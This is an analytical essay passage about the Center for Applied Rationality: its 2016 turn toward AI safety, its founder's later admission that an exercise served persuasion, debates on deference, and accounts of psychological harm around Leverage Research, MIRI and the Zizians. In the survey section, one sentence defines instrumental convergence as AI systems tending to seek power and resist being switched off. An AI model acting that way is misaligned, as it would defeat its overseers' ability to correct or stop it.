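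One supporter of the new focus answered that people can plan more ambitiously when everyone in a group knows the others are committed to AI safety. A programmer might leave a good job for a risky project if she trusts her colleagues not to switch to another cause next year. A CFAR that presented itself as neutral couldn't offer that assurance. This is an advantage for a research team, but in a school it creates an awkward incentive, because a student who decides that AI isn't the most important problem upsets other people's plans.

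CFAR's mission statement used the analogy of a driver who has chosen a direction and shouldn't slow down just because the choice might be wrong. In the discussion of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, a reader objected that an organisation, unlike a driver, can take several roads at once. CFAR was small, but it was already running both general and specialised workshops. Another reader asked for evidence that the people CFAR chose were unusually well placed to help the world, compared with equally intelligent people elsewhere.

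### The deworming example

The blogger Ozy Brennan tested CFAR's reasoning on a more ordinary cause, the charitable work of giving children in poor countries cheap tablets that kill intestinal worms. Brennan imagined a rationality school whose mission was deworming, and supposed that knowing how to read a scientific study is an important part of rationality. The staff might avoid teaching it. Or they might try out a class, notice that students became less enthusiastic about deworming, and conclude that learning to read studies makes people less rational.

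Deworming is a good example because a careful reader could easily lose some enthusiasm for it. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported that deworming in Kenyan schools had cut absence by about a quarter. In 2015 other researchers reanalysed the data, found errors and judged the evidence weaker, and economists then argued over the reanalysis. A student who became less certain after reading all this would have learned the lesson, but a school that judged its classes by enthusiasm for deworming would count that student as a failure.

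Defenders of CFAR replied in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement* that AI risk differs from deworming. They argued that a deworming charity already has a cheap treatment and mainly needs to know how well it works, whereas nobody has a solution to AI risk, so people who work on it need to reason better. One commenter, drawing on conversations with Salamon, added that her concern about AI came before the school. Salamon had concluded years earlier that AI might well destroy humanity, and she wanted a school because she found the problem extremely confusing.

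That corrects the history, but the incentive remains. A founder who fears AI has at least as much reason as Brennan's imaginary staff to like classes that make students fear it too.

Another commenter admitted that CFAR ran a higher risk of treating reasonable doubts about AI as bad reasoning, but thought that a school unable to avoid such a basic mistake would fail even if it had no cause to promote. The mistake is harder to notice than this suggests. Yudkowsky had devoted a whole book of the Sequences to the ways clever people defend what they already want to believe.

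The same commenter argued more persuasively that if good reasoning does lead to concern about AI, a school that hides this to look neutral will also distort what it teaches. A medical school doesn't have to be neutral about smoking, but it can point to decades of data on smoking deaths that critics can check. CFAR had no similar evidence to show a doubtful student.

### Salamon's promises and her admission

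Salamon replied in a follow-up on 12 December that several people had asked for neutrality because they cared about AI safety and wanted CFAR to attract a wider range of people. She offered to keep much of what they valued. CFAR would give students all the information they would want, including information its staff thought misleading or likely to lead to the wrong conclusion, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers on any side.

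One reader illustrated the first promise with a political example. Alice favours high taxes and generous public services, while Bob favours low taxes and little regulation. When Bob asks Alice what she knows about a policy, she could give him only the evidence for her own view. Under Salamon's rule, she would instead tell him everything relevant, or at least everything that someone with his opinions would find credible. Salamon confirmed that CFAR would seriously attempt this.

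She also promised that CFAR wouldn't use any method that would work less well if students understood it, which is a demanding test. Spacing out revision passes, because it helps students remember whether or not they know why the teacher does it. But CFAR would have to abandon a plan to seat each doubter next to a charming believer at dinner, because the doubters might feel less friendly towards their neighbours if they learned the reason.

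Salamon admitted that she had already failed her colleagues Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation. She wrote that she had "goofed this up" but blamed poor planning rather than deceit, comparing herself to someone who promises a friend a finished project by Tuesday and doesn't deliver it. The early plans had been mixed, and she later recalled that they included clubs and schools to improve the reasoning of hundreds of thousands of people. She expected a simpler mission to make honesty easier.

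A missed deadline is too mild a comparison. Someone who misses one can apologise and deliver the work late, but Smith and Galef had spent most of five years on an organisation whose purpose wasn't the one they had joined for.

### Internal double crux

Salamon returned to the subject in 2022. As an example of how her methods went wrong, she gave internal double crux, an exercise she had developed herself. It adapts double crux, which is for two people who disagree, for one person whose arguments and gut feelings conflict.

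She got the idea partly from the way mathematical people read a textbook. A reader may follow every line of a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² and still not see why it has to be true. The reader keeps asking why, and the result finally becomes obvious when they picture a square of dots. Adding 3 dots along two sides of a single dot makes a two-by-two square, adding 5 along two sides of that makes a three-by-three square, and so on.

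At workshops for possible AI safety researchers, participants spent about 90 minutes doing this with the question of whether AI risk was real. Suppose a programmer, Tom, says that AI could well destroy humanity within 30 years, but he is saving carefully for a pension that he can't touch for 40. He might proceed like this:

1. He gives each side of the disagreement a fair name, such as "the argument" and "what I actually expect".
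2. He speaks for his expectation. Every program he has worked on breaks in stupid ways, and he isn't sure that the word "AI" refers to anything real.
3. He switches to the argument, but first looks for what is true in the complaint. He agrees that programs are fragile, then points out that some now learn games without anyone teaching them tactics.
4. He goes back and forth until he finds a belief that matters to both sides, such as whether programs will ever be able to do AI research.
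5. He stops when he has a view that he can state without feeling an objection.

Tom could finish the exercise less worried than he began, if he discovers he has been repeating an argument he never believed. But according to *Comment reply*, Salamon featured the exercise prominently in the workshops for computer scientists and MIRI's summer fellows largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

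She now suspects that it often let people's verbal reasoning overrule their intuition, even when the reasoning was wrong. The comparison with mathematics obscures this danger because a textbook proof is almost always correct, so the reader's intuition has to catch up with it. But if an argument about AI is mistaken, Tom's unease may be the only sign that he has noticed.

Salamon described a man she called Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After an internal double crux session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about this. He returned to the work and burned out badly again about a year later.

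Bob might have gone back without the session, and people who have burned out once often burn out again. His case shows only that the exercise can leave someone confident about a bad decision. Salamon had several similar stories about other people and questions, which made her think that participants often used the exercise to convince themselves of things they already wanted to believe for other reasons. Many came to the workshops with reasons like these, hoping for a job or wanting the staff to respect them.

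### How the predictions turned out

Salamon's 2022 account strongly supports the lawyer's prediction about methods. She wrote that she had sincerely tried to avoid persuasion and had used all the correct phrases about helping people think. But she could see within days whether an exercise made people consider a career in AI safety, admire CFAR or seem willing to defer to MIRI, whereas evidence that it had helped anyone's research might take years to appear, or never appear.

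Teachers can bias reasoning training towards recruitment without intending to. Suppose they try 20 exercises, all designed to improve reasoning, and keep the five after which participants seem most concerned about AI. Those five will tend to be persuasive, whether or not they improve anyone's reasoning.

Salamon's account also comes close to what Brennan had feared. At the time, she believed that people struggled to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their epistemic rationality. On that assumption, a class that leaves people more worried about AI must have filled a gap, and a participant who still has doubts must need more training. Brennan had imagined CFAR dropping a useful class because it made people doubt AI risk, but Salamon did not report that this had ever happened.

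Salamon wrote that programmes to assist MIRI's research were sometimes fruitful, and that Focusing gained standing at CFAR partly because it had helped researchers make concrete progress. A cause is supposed to improve a school in this way, by giving it hard problems on which to try its methods, and Salamon would have liked much more of it.

The losses of donors and students are harder to judge. Nobody knows how many sceptical students stayed away. With Open Philanthropy's continued support, CFAR could afford to lose a few small donors, but when donors who want neutrality leave and a donor interested in AI risk gives more, the organisation has less reason to be neutral.

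Some of the harm would probably have happened without the announcement. Salamon had hoped to reduce AI risk since before CFAR existed, and MIRI's summer programme began in 2015, when CFAR still presented itself as neutral. Changing how CFAR described itself could not have removed her reasons to favour persuasive exercises. For the same reason, splitting CFAR in two would have helped only if the school for general reasoning had teachers whose income, friends and reputation didn't depend on what their students concluded about AI.

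This is one insider's tentative account. Salamon called the essay "personal guesswork", warned that almost every sentence needed more caveats, and said that others at CFAR had different views. She had also changed her mind about organisations like CFAR around 2020, and may have reinterpreted earlier events to fit. But she had little reason to exaggerate the faults of an exercise she had invented and workshops she had led.

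### Narrative syncing and deference

A month before *Comment reply*, Salamon published a LessWrong essay about "narrative syncing", her term for saying something that sounds like information but is mainly meant to get a group to act or talk in the same way. For example, when a child announces that the sand is lava, the other children take it as the start of a game and don't correct the claim.

Repeating a group's view becomes a problem when listeners mistake it for the speaker's own conclusion. Suppose a student at her first workshop asks how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and an instructor answers, "Pretty likely." He may have thought about it for years, or he may only be repeating what people in the group say, and she can't tell which. If she repeats his answer at the next workshop, newcomers there will count her as another person who has reached the same conclusion.

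A group can become less accurate when its members copy one another. Suppose 25 people consider a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If 24 of them copy the first person, the group will be right only 60% of the time, although an outsider will see all 25 agree.

Deferring to experts is often sensible, since few patients could check their doctor's reasoning. But participants at the workshops for computer scientists had almost nothing to check, because most of MIRI's research was secret. Salamon therefore tried to make the workshops impressive and show off the staff's thinking, hoping that people could judge from this whether MIRI was likely to be good at research. This is a poor test, because someone can be brilliant in conversation and still spend years on an approach that fails, as happened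 with much of MIRI's secret work.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel raised a related worry in a June 2022 EA Forum essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's pessimism, given his earlier predictions. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. Readers objected that Yudkowsky had been about 20 at the time and that Garfinkel had picked out failures. Both objections are reasonable, but neither answers his main point that anyone who defers to an expert should look at the expert's record.

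Not all members of the community wanted to defer. In a comment on the 2016 announcement, James Miller proposed that rationalists choose a leader for whom many of them would make sacrifices. Alex Mennen replied that this would create a single point of failure and make the leader's mistakes more harmful. Readers gave Mennen's reply 15 points and Miller's proposal three.

Disagreeing with CFAR's own leaders was harder. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon recalls that she used to feel she had to present CFAR as run in the best or most rational way. If someone publicly suggested an improvement, she thought she must adopt it, refute it or keep such people from making similar comments again, for example by telling them less about CFAR's plans. This is worse than liking a persuasive exercise, because it kept away criticism that might have corrected the mistake.

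She also thinks she and some colleagues claimed more authority about good reasoning than they deserved. Many guests came wanting CFAR to do something to them, such as make them more rational so they could be better effective altruists, and some of the staff wanted the same.

CFAR now tries to avoid this. Salamon no longer claims that its way of working is the best available, only that its staff believe in it. On the last day of the November 2025 workshop, participants spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing, in which one person works on anything they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps as directed. CFAR's curriculum developers, of whom there are now around eight, all work part-time, and Salamon hopes that having other jobs will make it easier for them to ask whether CFAR should change course or close. That seems likely, but CFAR still depends on donors, and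 many of the people interested in its workshops already worry about AI.

### Kinder judgments of CFAR

Others who knew CFAR well viewed the 2016 change more favourably. Andrew Critch, one of the four founders, supported it wholeheartedly. He wrote under the name Academian that CFAR had already created a great deal of value without focusing on AI, and that it was time to trade some of its breadth for a more direct effect.

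The lawyer who opposed the change had no doubt that rationalist ideas could help awkward young engineers build a satisfying social life and get 10% to 20% more done, but was disappointed, having hoped to see rationalist mayors, professors and Olympic athletes. Another commenter thought this too gloomy, and credited the community with start-ups outside AI and with help to effective altruists working on many causes. They also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had relied on volunteers inspired by CFAR to organise the conference that won Elon Musk's support.

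In the discussion of *Comment reply*, another commenter asked how much of the trouble came from CFAR and how much from its surroundings. Teachers of rationality need quick and reliable feedback, and AI safety offers even less than teaching does. The Bay Area may be the best place in the world to raise money for a persuasive idea. The commenter concluded that the area could benefit greatly from teachers of rationality but might be the wrong place to develop the skills.

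Salamon still thinks the old mainline workshops did many people real good. Many guests told her that a workshop was the first place they had made friends since college, ten or more years earlier. She sees this as more than a side effect, because she thinks people reason better with friends who can question the real causes of their choices. At CFAR, guests often discussed why they were actually in a career rather than why a sensible person might choose it.

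The kinder judgments don't contradict her account of internal double crux, because they are mostly about what participants gained for themselves, while she mostly criticises the programmes where MIRI hoped to find researchers. Someone could attend a mainline workshop, make close friends, learn to plan and never do the exercise on AI risk.

### Academic critics

Scholars outside the community have made similar criticisms of AI safety as a whole. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how people in the field decide what counts as knowledge. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes.

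They argued that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this field. A student might read a forum, get career advice from an organisation that considers AI risk the most important problem, win a prize from a funder that agrees, and then publish research that the next student reads on the forum. The student never has to convince anyone who began with different assumptions. The moral belief that the risk matters most spreads together with the factual belief that it is large.

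This fits CFAR well, since its participants, teachers and donors came largely from the same network. But many academic fields, including climate science, also recruit students who already care about the subject. The difference is that a climate scientist's forecasts can fail in public within a few years. A study of forums and prizes can show that the number of people who hold the community's beliefs is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as in the example of 25 people who copy each other, but it can't show that the beliefs are false.

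Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) made a much harsher argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI systems, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the community. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics by following the people and ideas that connect these movements. They argued that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movements, and that companies use talk of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability for harm they cause now.

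Brennan, who had criticised CFAR in 2016, defended the wider community against this argument in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024. Brennan objected that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal, including some who want to build advanced AI as fast as possible and others who want to stop it. In 2023, when the term was already spreading online, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had complained that it resembled a conspiracy theory and left out a long tradition of left-wing hopes for technology.

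The history shows that the movements shared many members and ideas. That is little evidence of whether CFAR's classes worked or whether an argument about AI is sound, because a correct idea can develop from a bad one. Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they discuss engineering. They point out that testers can check a system with a definite purpose against that purpose, but nobody can say what would adequately test a system that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky, whose community they were attacking, also thinks nobody should build such a system now, but because he believes it would kill everyone.

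### Whether careful argument brings people to agree

Salamon used to assume that people dismiss AI risk because they reason badly. If that is right, many sceptics who are good at judging evidence should become worried after spending long enough on the arguments.

In 2024, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which is close to a test of this. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent forecasting records. For eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for cruxes. At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

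The groups came to understand each other's positions much better but hardly changed their own. The study had 22 participants, too few to show who was right. Good forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI. In an earlier tournament, such forecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so in July of that year. But the result makes it hard to argue that anyone who studies the case and remains unconvinced must be irrational.

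A 2025 survey fits the older view but does not establish it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the field's basic ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resist being switched off. Perhaps learning such ideas makes people worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about them. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher would have to teach the ideas to randomly chosen experts and see whether they became more worried than the rest. Even then, a rise in worry would show only that the lessons persuade people, which Salamon had already seen at her workshops.

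## Psychological harm, high-pressure groups and the duty of care

Exercises that can change a person's beliefs or career might also harm them. In October 2021, two former insiders published accounts of severe distress in organisations close to CFAR or MIRI. By early 2025, six people had died in incidents linked to a small group whose central figure had attended CFAR programmes.

### How training might cause harm

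People who think such training can be dangerous usually have in mind a process like this:

1. Someone spends days or months in a secluded setting, trying to change their own habits of thought.
2. The people in charge have higher status and seem to understand minds better, so the newcomer trusts them over their own doubts.
3. The newcomer believes that humanity's survival depends on the work, so exhaustion and distress seem a small price.
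4. Friends outside the group drop away, and nobody is left to point out that something is wrong.

There is good evidence that intensive group work can hurt people and that the risk depends partly on the leader. In 1971 Irvin Yalom and Morton Lieberman reported on 209 university students who had joined encounter groups, where people spend many hours telling each other frankly what they feel. They judged that 16 students had suffered lasting harm. The riskiest groups had forceful, charismatic leaders who pushed people to reveal themselves. The leaders were also poor at noticing who was suffering, and much worse at it than other members.

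Psychologists have also shown that people can go along with a group's mistakes when they lose outside checks. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often.

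The evidence on how people are affected by believing that humanity's survival is at stake is only personal testimony, and it is mixed. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed Mike Blume, who had lived in Benton House, the community's first group house. Blume used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the whole future depended on it. He had arrived depressed and unemployed, but he learned to program, found a job and recovered. Nobody has tested whether seclusion, status, high stakes and isolation do more harm together than separately, so their combined effect is still conjecture.

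### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011, separately from MIRI and CFAR. Its members, many of whom lived together in Oakland, spent years studying and altering their own minds. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, the writer Lydia Laurenson traces some of them to the rationalist community. One had read LessWrong and been a visiting fellow at MIRI, and another had discovered the community through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Jaan Tallinn, who also paid for students to attend CFAR, gave Leverage its first $100,000. Leverage used many methods, including Focusing, which CFAR taught.

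Anders thought that people act on their beliefs to achieve a few basic goals. In a technique called charting, members drew diagrams of the beliefs behind an unwanted habit and then tried to change those beliefs. One man traced his discomfort around strangers to ideas about who counts as creepy. He talked these ideas over with a colleague until they no longer seemed true, and suddenly felt much calmer.

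Later the members added bodywork, in which one person touches another to bring up feelings or images. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, who was skilled at it, called a meeting about its safety. Colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes, and she proposed slowing the research. She says Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. He told Laurenson he had thought Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise the method.

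By the end of that year some members believed that harmful mental "objects", which some called demons, could spread from person to person like germs. One working group asked a member to stop seeing a good friend for this reason, and he left the group. Anders broke up most of the organisation in June 2019.

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, described this period in an essay that the EA Forum dates to 13 October 2021. Laurenson quotes passages in which Curzi describes months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and praying for hours to get rid of demons. Some former colleagues were grateful to her but disputed what she had written about other people. Curzi also believed that at least one person had suffered a "full-on psychic break". Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely meant, who denied it, and found little evidence that anyone at Leverage had become psychotic.

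Laurenson is a close friend of one of her main sources. Former members still disagree about basic facts. A LessWrong post claimed that Leverage expected paid members to take part in charting sessions. Rowe, who handled human resources at Leverage, replied that charting was always optional. Even if it was, members may have found it hard to refuse, since Leverage provided many of them with their job, home, meals and friends. An internal inquiry in 2022 attributed many of the bad experiences to an intense and unusual project. Crotteau and another former member, neither of whom feels fully recovered, told Laurenson that the inquiry had "whitewashed" what happened.

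In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 supported much of Curzi's account. They rated Leverage about 9 for how much it distorted people's sense of reality, and rated none of the other groups, including MIRI and CFAR, above about 7. These scores are only impressions, but a score as high as 7 is not reassuring about the other groups.

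Leverage is weak evidence about the effects of fearing AI. Most members had decided early on that nobody could work on AI safely and hoped to improve the world by understanding people instead, but they still put themselves under enormous pressure.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

A few days after Curzi's essay appeared, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, posted a long account on LessWrong of her experience at and around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote that she became psychotic in late 2017 and spent time in a psychiatric hospital, and she thought the culture around her had contributed. Colleagues often discussed the end of the world and kept some of their research secret. They also worried that publishing the wrong idea could bring dangerous AI closer, which might lead someone who took the risk seriously to fear their own thoughts.

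Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had given too little weight to the influence of Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI. Vassar disagreed, and Alexander amended his comment after the two talked. They now agreed that several related cases of psychosis had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of that group. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had contributed, which Vassar denied. Other readers complained that comparing MIRI and CFAR with Leverage belittled what Curzi had gone through.

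Taylor's account is mostly about a workplace, so it provides little evidence of how CFAR's classes affected ordinary participants. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new research private, which makes her description of the secrecy credible. It is much harder to establish whether the secrecy contributed to her illness, because many people worked under the same conditions without becoming psychotic.

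### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose group of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who attended CFAR programmes in 2016. In November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the exit of a rural retreat centre in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding an alumni reunion. They accused MIRI and CFAR of discriminating against transgender women, among other things. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four.

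Six people later died in four incidents. The charges in the table are allegations, as they stood in August 2025.

| Date | Incident | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Attackers stab Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California; he survives and shoots Emma Borhanian dead | Two of his tenants face charges of attempted murder, and of murder over Borhanian's death |
| December 2022 | Someone shoots Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania; their daughter, an associate of LaSota, denies killing them | None for the killings |
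| 17 January 2025 | Someone stabs Lind to death before he can testify about the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
| 20 January 2025 | A gunfight in Vermont kills David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a passenger in the car he had stopped | Teresa Youngblut faces a charge of murdering Maland, for which prosecutors seek the death penalty |

Police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two others in February 2025. LaSota faced charges involving trespass and weapons, but none over the deaths.

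Borhanian was one of the four people at the 2019 protest, so the group had a direct connection with CFAR. Some of the people charged later had a weaker connection. According to Brennan, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest apart from reading her blog, which was hostile to CFAR. If he did kill Lind, CFAR's classes are an unlikely cause.

Brennan thinks the violence followed from a theory of decision-making that requires people to escalate whenever someone threatens them. The theory has some logic, since nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back at any cost. But it works only if the other side knows about the policy and cares about the consequences, and a landlord demanding rent or a police officer stopping a car probably doesn't know about it. Brennan admits that this explanation is speculative because the group has no former members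 to interview.

### Why the groups formed

Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, spoke to ten people connected with these or similar groups, including former partners and other acquaintances. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that have held very strange beliefs, and some of these groups apparently did no harm.

Part of Brennan's explanation is that the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and let them help save the world. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems. They arrive hoping to be transformed, but find a community of ordinary people with some useful statistics and a few good habits. Many also learn that they lack the skills or the health to work on AI safety, which they believe matters more than anything else. A small group that offers to fix their minds and give them a heroic task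 can then be very attractive.

The community also admires people who act on unusual conclusions, even when this means breaking rules. Brennan credits this habit with early warnings about COVID-19 and AI, but it also makes mistaken conclusions more harmful. Writing a thesis about a mistaken theory of psychology does little damage, but at Leverage, a member who declared during an exercise that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation.

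Taylor told Brennan that some people reject conventional experts but are not good enough at forming their own conclusions, so they "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". A student who learns at a workshop to distrust widely accepted views might therefore come to depend more on a confident friend.

Brennan's most useful observation is that the troubled groups spent their days differently from the healthier ones. Members of the troubled groups described tense conversations of up to ten hours about each other's motives, including one about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. Residents of Benton House remembered learning to drive, writing and cooking thirty eggs in a wok. Even within Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as starting a cryptocurrency, stayed healthier than those that spent their time examining one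 another. These teams shared a founder and many living arrangements, which suggests that the work mattered. But people weren't assigned to teams at random, and the most troubled members may have preferred the psychological work.

Other explanations fit some of the cases better:

- **Vulnerable people.** Many members of the harmful groups were already ill, poor or cut off from their families. Brennan thinks this made them easier to mistreat and less able to leave. Blume's recovery shows that it didn't determine what happened to them.
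- **Ordinary rates of trouble.** One interviewee suspected that rationalists have no more abuse or violence than other people, and that theirs attracts attention because it has an unusual philosophical justification.
- **Particular leaders.** A former member of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, said that it was wonderful whenever its leader was away. People from Leverage said that no single person was to blame there.
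- **The ideas themselves.** Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed beliefs more than manipulation. Yet thousands of people have read the same essays and gone on to lead quiet lives, so the ideas can't be enough on their own.

These explanations are compatible. Fear, having nowhere else to go, a domineering leader and a theory that excuses cruelty do more harm in combination than separately. CFAR's workshops lacked some of these conditions, since most participants went home after four or five days. Brennan adds that CFAR tests its new exercises mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and never held eight-hour sessions like Leverage's. The risk was probably greater for staff and regular visitors, who stayed much longer.

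### What a few cases can show

Showing that rationalist groups go wrong unusually often would require knowing how many there have been and how often similar groups go wrong elsewhere. A commenter in the 2021 discussion of Curzi's essay guessed that there were about 50 small groups connected with effective altruism or rationality. If Brennan's half-dozen were among them, they would make up 12%. But Brennan's count includes groups that seem to have been harmless, the commenter's estimate includes ordinary charities, and nobody has made the same count for theatre companies or start-ups.

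The figures for CFAR are better, though still small. Salamon estimated in the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that about 1,800 people had attended events of four and a half days or longer. She knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or shortly after a workshop.

We can compare this with a rough estimate of how many cases would occur by chance. In 2019 Hannah Jongsma and colleagues combined studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. If "shortly after" means within two weeks, the expected number among CFAR's guests is:

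1,800 × (2 / 52) × (27 / 100,000) ≈ 0.02

Two cases are far more than that, but the comparison is unfair to CFAR. The figure of 27 leaves out mania and includes people much older than a typical participant. Both participants had had what may have been milder episodes before, and people with such a history are much more likely to have another. One had taken cannabis during an exercise. Salamon knew of a third episode in someone who had been accepted but hadn't yet attended. That suggests a high rate among applicants even without a workshop, but we can't calculate that rate without knowing how many people were waiting to attend, and for how long.

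A workshop could therefore plausibly set off an episode in someone already at risk, but the size of the risk is very uncertain. With only two cases, the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from about one guest in 7,000 to one in 250. Salamon may also have missed some cases, as the leaders in Yalom and Lieberman's study did.

One critic in the same discussion thought the community showed too little curiosity about this. The critic argued that rationality is largely about telling what is real, so a good workshop ought to help people prone to psychosis. Another reader compared the techniques to a powerful computer system that helps experts but leaves beginners with a broken machine. Salamon said she had spent perhaps 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the problem. She suspected that episodes often begin when a mind tries to reorganise itself, but didn't claim to know.

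### Sabien's warning and Salamon's reply

When CFAR announced in 2025 that its workshops would return, Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who had left in 2019 after three years on the staff, commented that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He wrote that some of the people involved had agendas, often undisclosed, that could push a participant's interests to third place or lower. He had thought that a duty to put participants first was as universal among teachers as confidentiality is among therapists, but had found that some of his colleagues didn't share it. He added that in June 2022 he had told one of them to stay out of any such project and had received no reply.

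Sabien also wrote that these problems hadn't affected "95+%" of participants, though this was an impression, not a count. At 95%, about 90 of the 1,800 guests would have had some problem of this kind. He argued that satisfied guests prove little, because when a practice harms only a few people, nearly everyone else will be puzzled by the complaint. For example, if staff treated 2% of guests badly, a workshop of 25 would have a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of including none of them.

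Salamon denied the charge. She said that she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She wrote that the mistakes she had admitted to in 2022 concerned how groups form opinions, not honesty or kindness towards individuals. A reader pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased by it, and Salamon accepted that this might be true.

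A colleague from the workshops for computer scientists supported her, but described a tension between encouraging participants to open up and assessing them for jobs at MIRI. About a quarter of the programme was circling, in which people describe their feelings. Staff might spend days in personal conversations with a participant, then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the person wasn't good enough for MIRI. The colleague knew of no case in which staff had exploited anyone, and thought they had handled the tension well. Still, few employers ask applicants to discuss their inner conflicts with the people deciding whether to hire them.

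Sabien said he was being as specific as he could, but he gave no examples. One reader reasonably objected that CFAR couldn't answer a charge without details and that people might gossip about it for years. Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Sabien knew the organisation from the inside but was reportedly unhappy with how it had treated him. Salamon knows her own intentions better than anyone, but perhaps not how she affected other people.

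She conceded that she had harmed some people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Some of them thought their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept working at CFAR or MIRI, so they stayed in jobs that most people would have left. Most of those harmed were not guests at the general workshops. She also suspected that a number of participants had suffered damage to their skills or outlook that neither they nor the staff could easily notice.

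CFAR's responsibilities outside its classes are another difficulty. In the 2021 discussion of Curzi's essay, a commenter accused CFAR's leaders of noticing abuse in the community and tolerating it. Another replied that CFAR had publicly denied knowing about the conduct of Black Lotus's leader before it acted against him, and had admitted serious failures in his case. Salamon wrote that she should have recognised the problem much sooner, and that neither she nor anyone she knew of was doing the work needed to protect a community of many hundreds of people. She now warns that CFAR's alumni are not a carefully vetted group.

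### Advice about mania and psychosis

The 2025 announcement advises people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It also asks everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home. If someone shows early signs of an episode, Salamon suggests sleeping, avoiding alcohol and coffee, doing gardening or washing up instead of philosophy, and perhaps seeing a psychiatrist.

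The advice suits the two cases she knows of, because both people had earlier signs of trouble. It can't help people who have no such history, or who had a mild episode and didn't recognise it. Others may hear a warning and decide to take the risk. In 2016 Leverage told its recruits that its techniques appeared to cause severe depression and paranoia. James Dama, a scientist who wanted to leave academia, heard the warning and moved across the country to join the following year. He told Laurenson that he still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

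## Attempts to check the training against outside results

CFAR knew of two psychotic episodes because they happened during a workshop or soon after it. Slower effects, good or bad, are much harder to notice. Staff could usually tell by the last evening whether participants had enjoyed a class, but it might take ten years to learn whether the class had made someone better at choosing AI safety research projects. A school in this position tends to keep the exercises its students and teachers like, and it can't tell which of them, if any, are excellent.

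### Yudkowsky's essays on verification

Yudkowsky described this problem three years before CFAR existed. In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, from March 2009, he warned that schools of rationality might repeat a pattern that the psychologist Robyn Dawes had criticized in psychotherapy. Schools of therapy had multiplied, although hardly any could show that its method worked better than the others. A therapist sees many patients recover, but never sees how the same patients would have done with a different therapist or with none.

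In *3 Levels of Rationality Verification*, published the same month, he sorted possible tests by what they could be used for:

- **Reputational tests** judge a whole school by its success at something difficult, such as running a hedge fund. They are hard to fake, but they don't reveal which lessons helped.
- **Experimental tests** can be given to a hundred students at a time, so a teacher can compare two ways of teaching. A good questionnaire may be enough, as long as nobody gains by lying.
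- **Organisational tests** have to work even when people want to cheat, for example because a job depends on the score. A long record of public forecasts might qualify, since nobody can look up the answers in advance.

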